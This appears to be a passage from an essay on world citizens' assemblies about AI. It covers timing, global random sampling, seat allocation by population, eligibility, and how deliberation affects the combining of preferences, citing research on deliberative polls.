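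*World citizen assembly about AI* warns against holding a world assembly too early. An assembly on the environment in the early 1970s might have prioritized air pollution and left climate change for later, and people might then have treated the matter as settled. The author doubts that the risks of very powerful AI would come up in most countries, and fears that the first global assembly could be the last. This is a good argument for scheduling a second assembly before the first one meets, but a weaker one for waiting, because companies are making the decisions in the meantime.

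Sampling is also harder across the world than within Taiwan because there is no list of everyone on Earth to draw from. For a Global Assembly on the climate in 2021, organisers drew 100 places at random, giving densely populated areas a higher chance, and local groups then looked for candidates nearby. This method gives remote villagers a real chance of being chosen, but their selection depends on whom the local group approaches.

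If 100 assembly members were chosen in proportion to world population, about 18 would come from India and 17 from China, while Tuvalu would have about a 1 in 8,200 chance of getting a seat. Giving every country one seat would instead give people in small countries far more weight than people in large ones. Members would also need interpreters. Those from some countries, such as dictatorships, may not feel free to disagree with their governments in front of strangers, so an assembly could include a proportional number of them and still not learn what they think.

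### Who is eligible, and how to combine the answers

A lottery gives an equal chance only to the people on its list, and someone has to choose that list before the draw. The industry forum covered India and the United States, which have about 22% of the world's population. If its organisers had drawn the same number of people from each country, each American would have been about four times as likely to be chosen as each Indian. Most assemblies also exclude children, and none can include animals or people not yet born, though organisers could reserve seats for people who speak for them.

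Deliberation may make it easier to combine people's final answers, though it doesn't settle how to do so either. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean compared people's rankings before and after deliberative polls. Afterwards, the rankings were closer to fitting along a single line, like preferences about the speed of the cars. Rankings that fit along a line keep majority votes from forming a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The change was greater on issues that people had thought about less, which probably include most questions about AI.

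The participants came closer to agreeing on what their disagreement was about, though they didn't generally come to agree with each other more. If 60% of an assembly still wants an AI to drive fast and 40% wants it to drive slowly, the organisers have to choose a rule for combining their answers.
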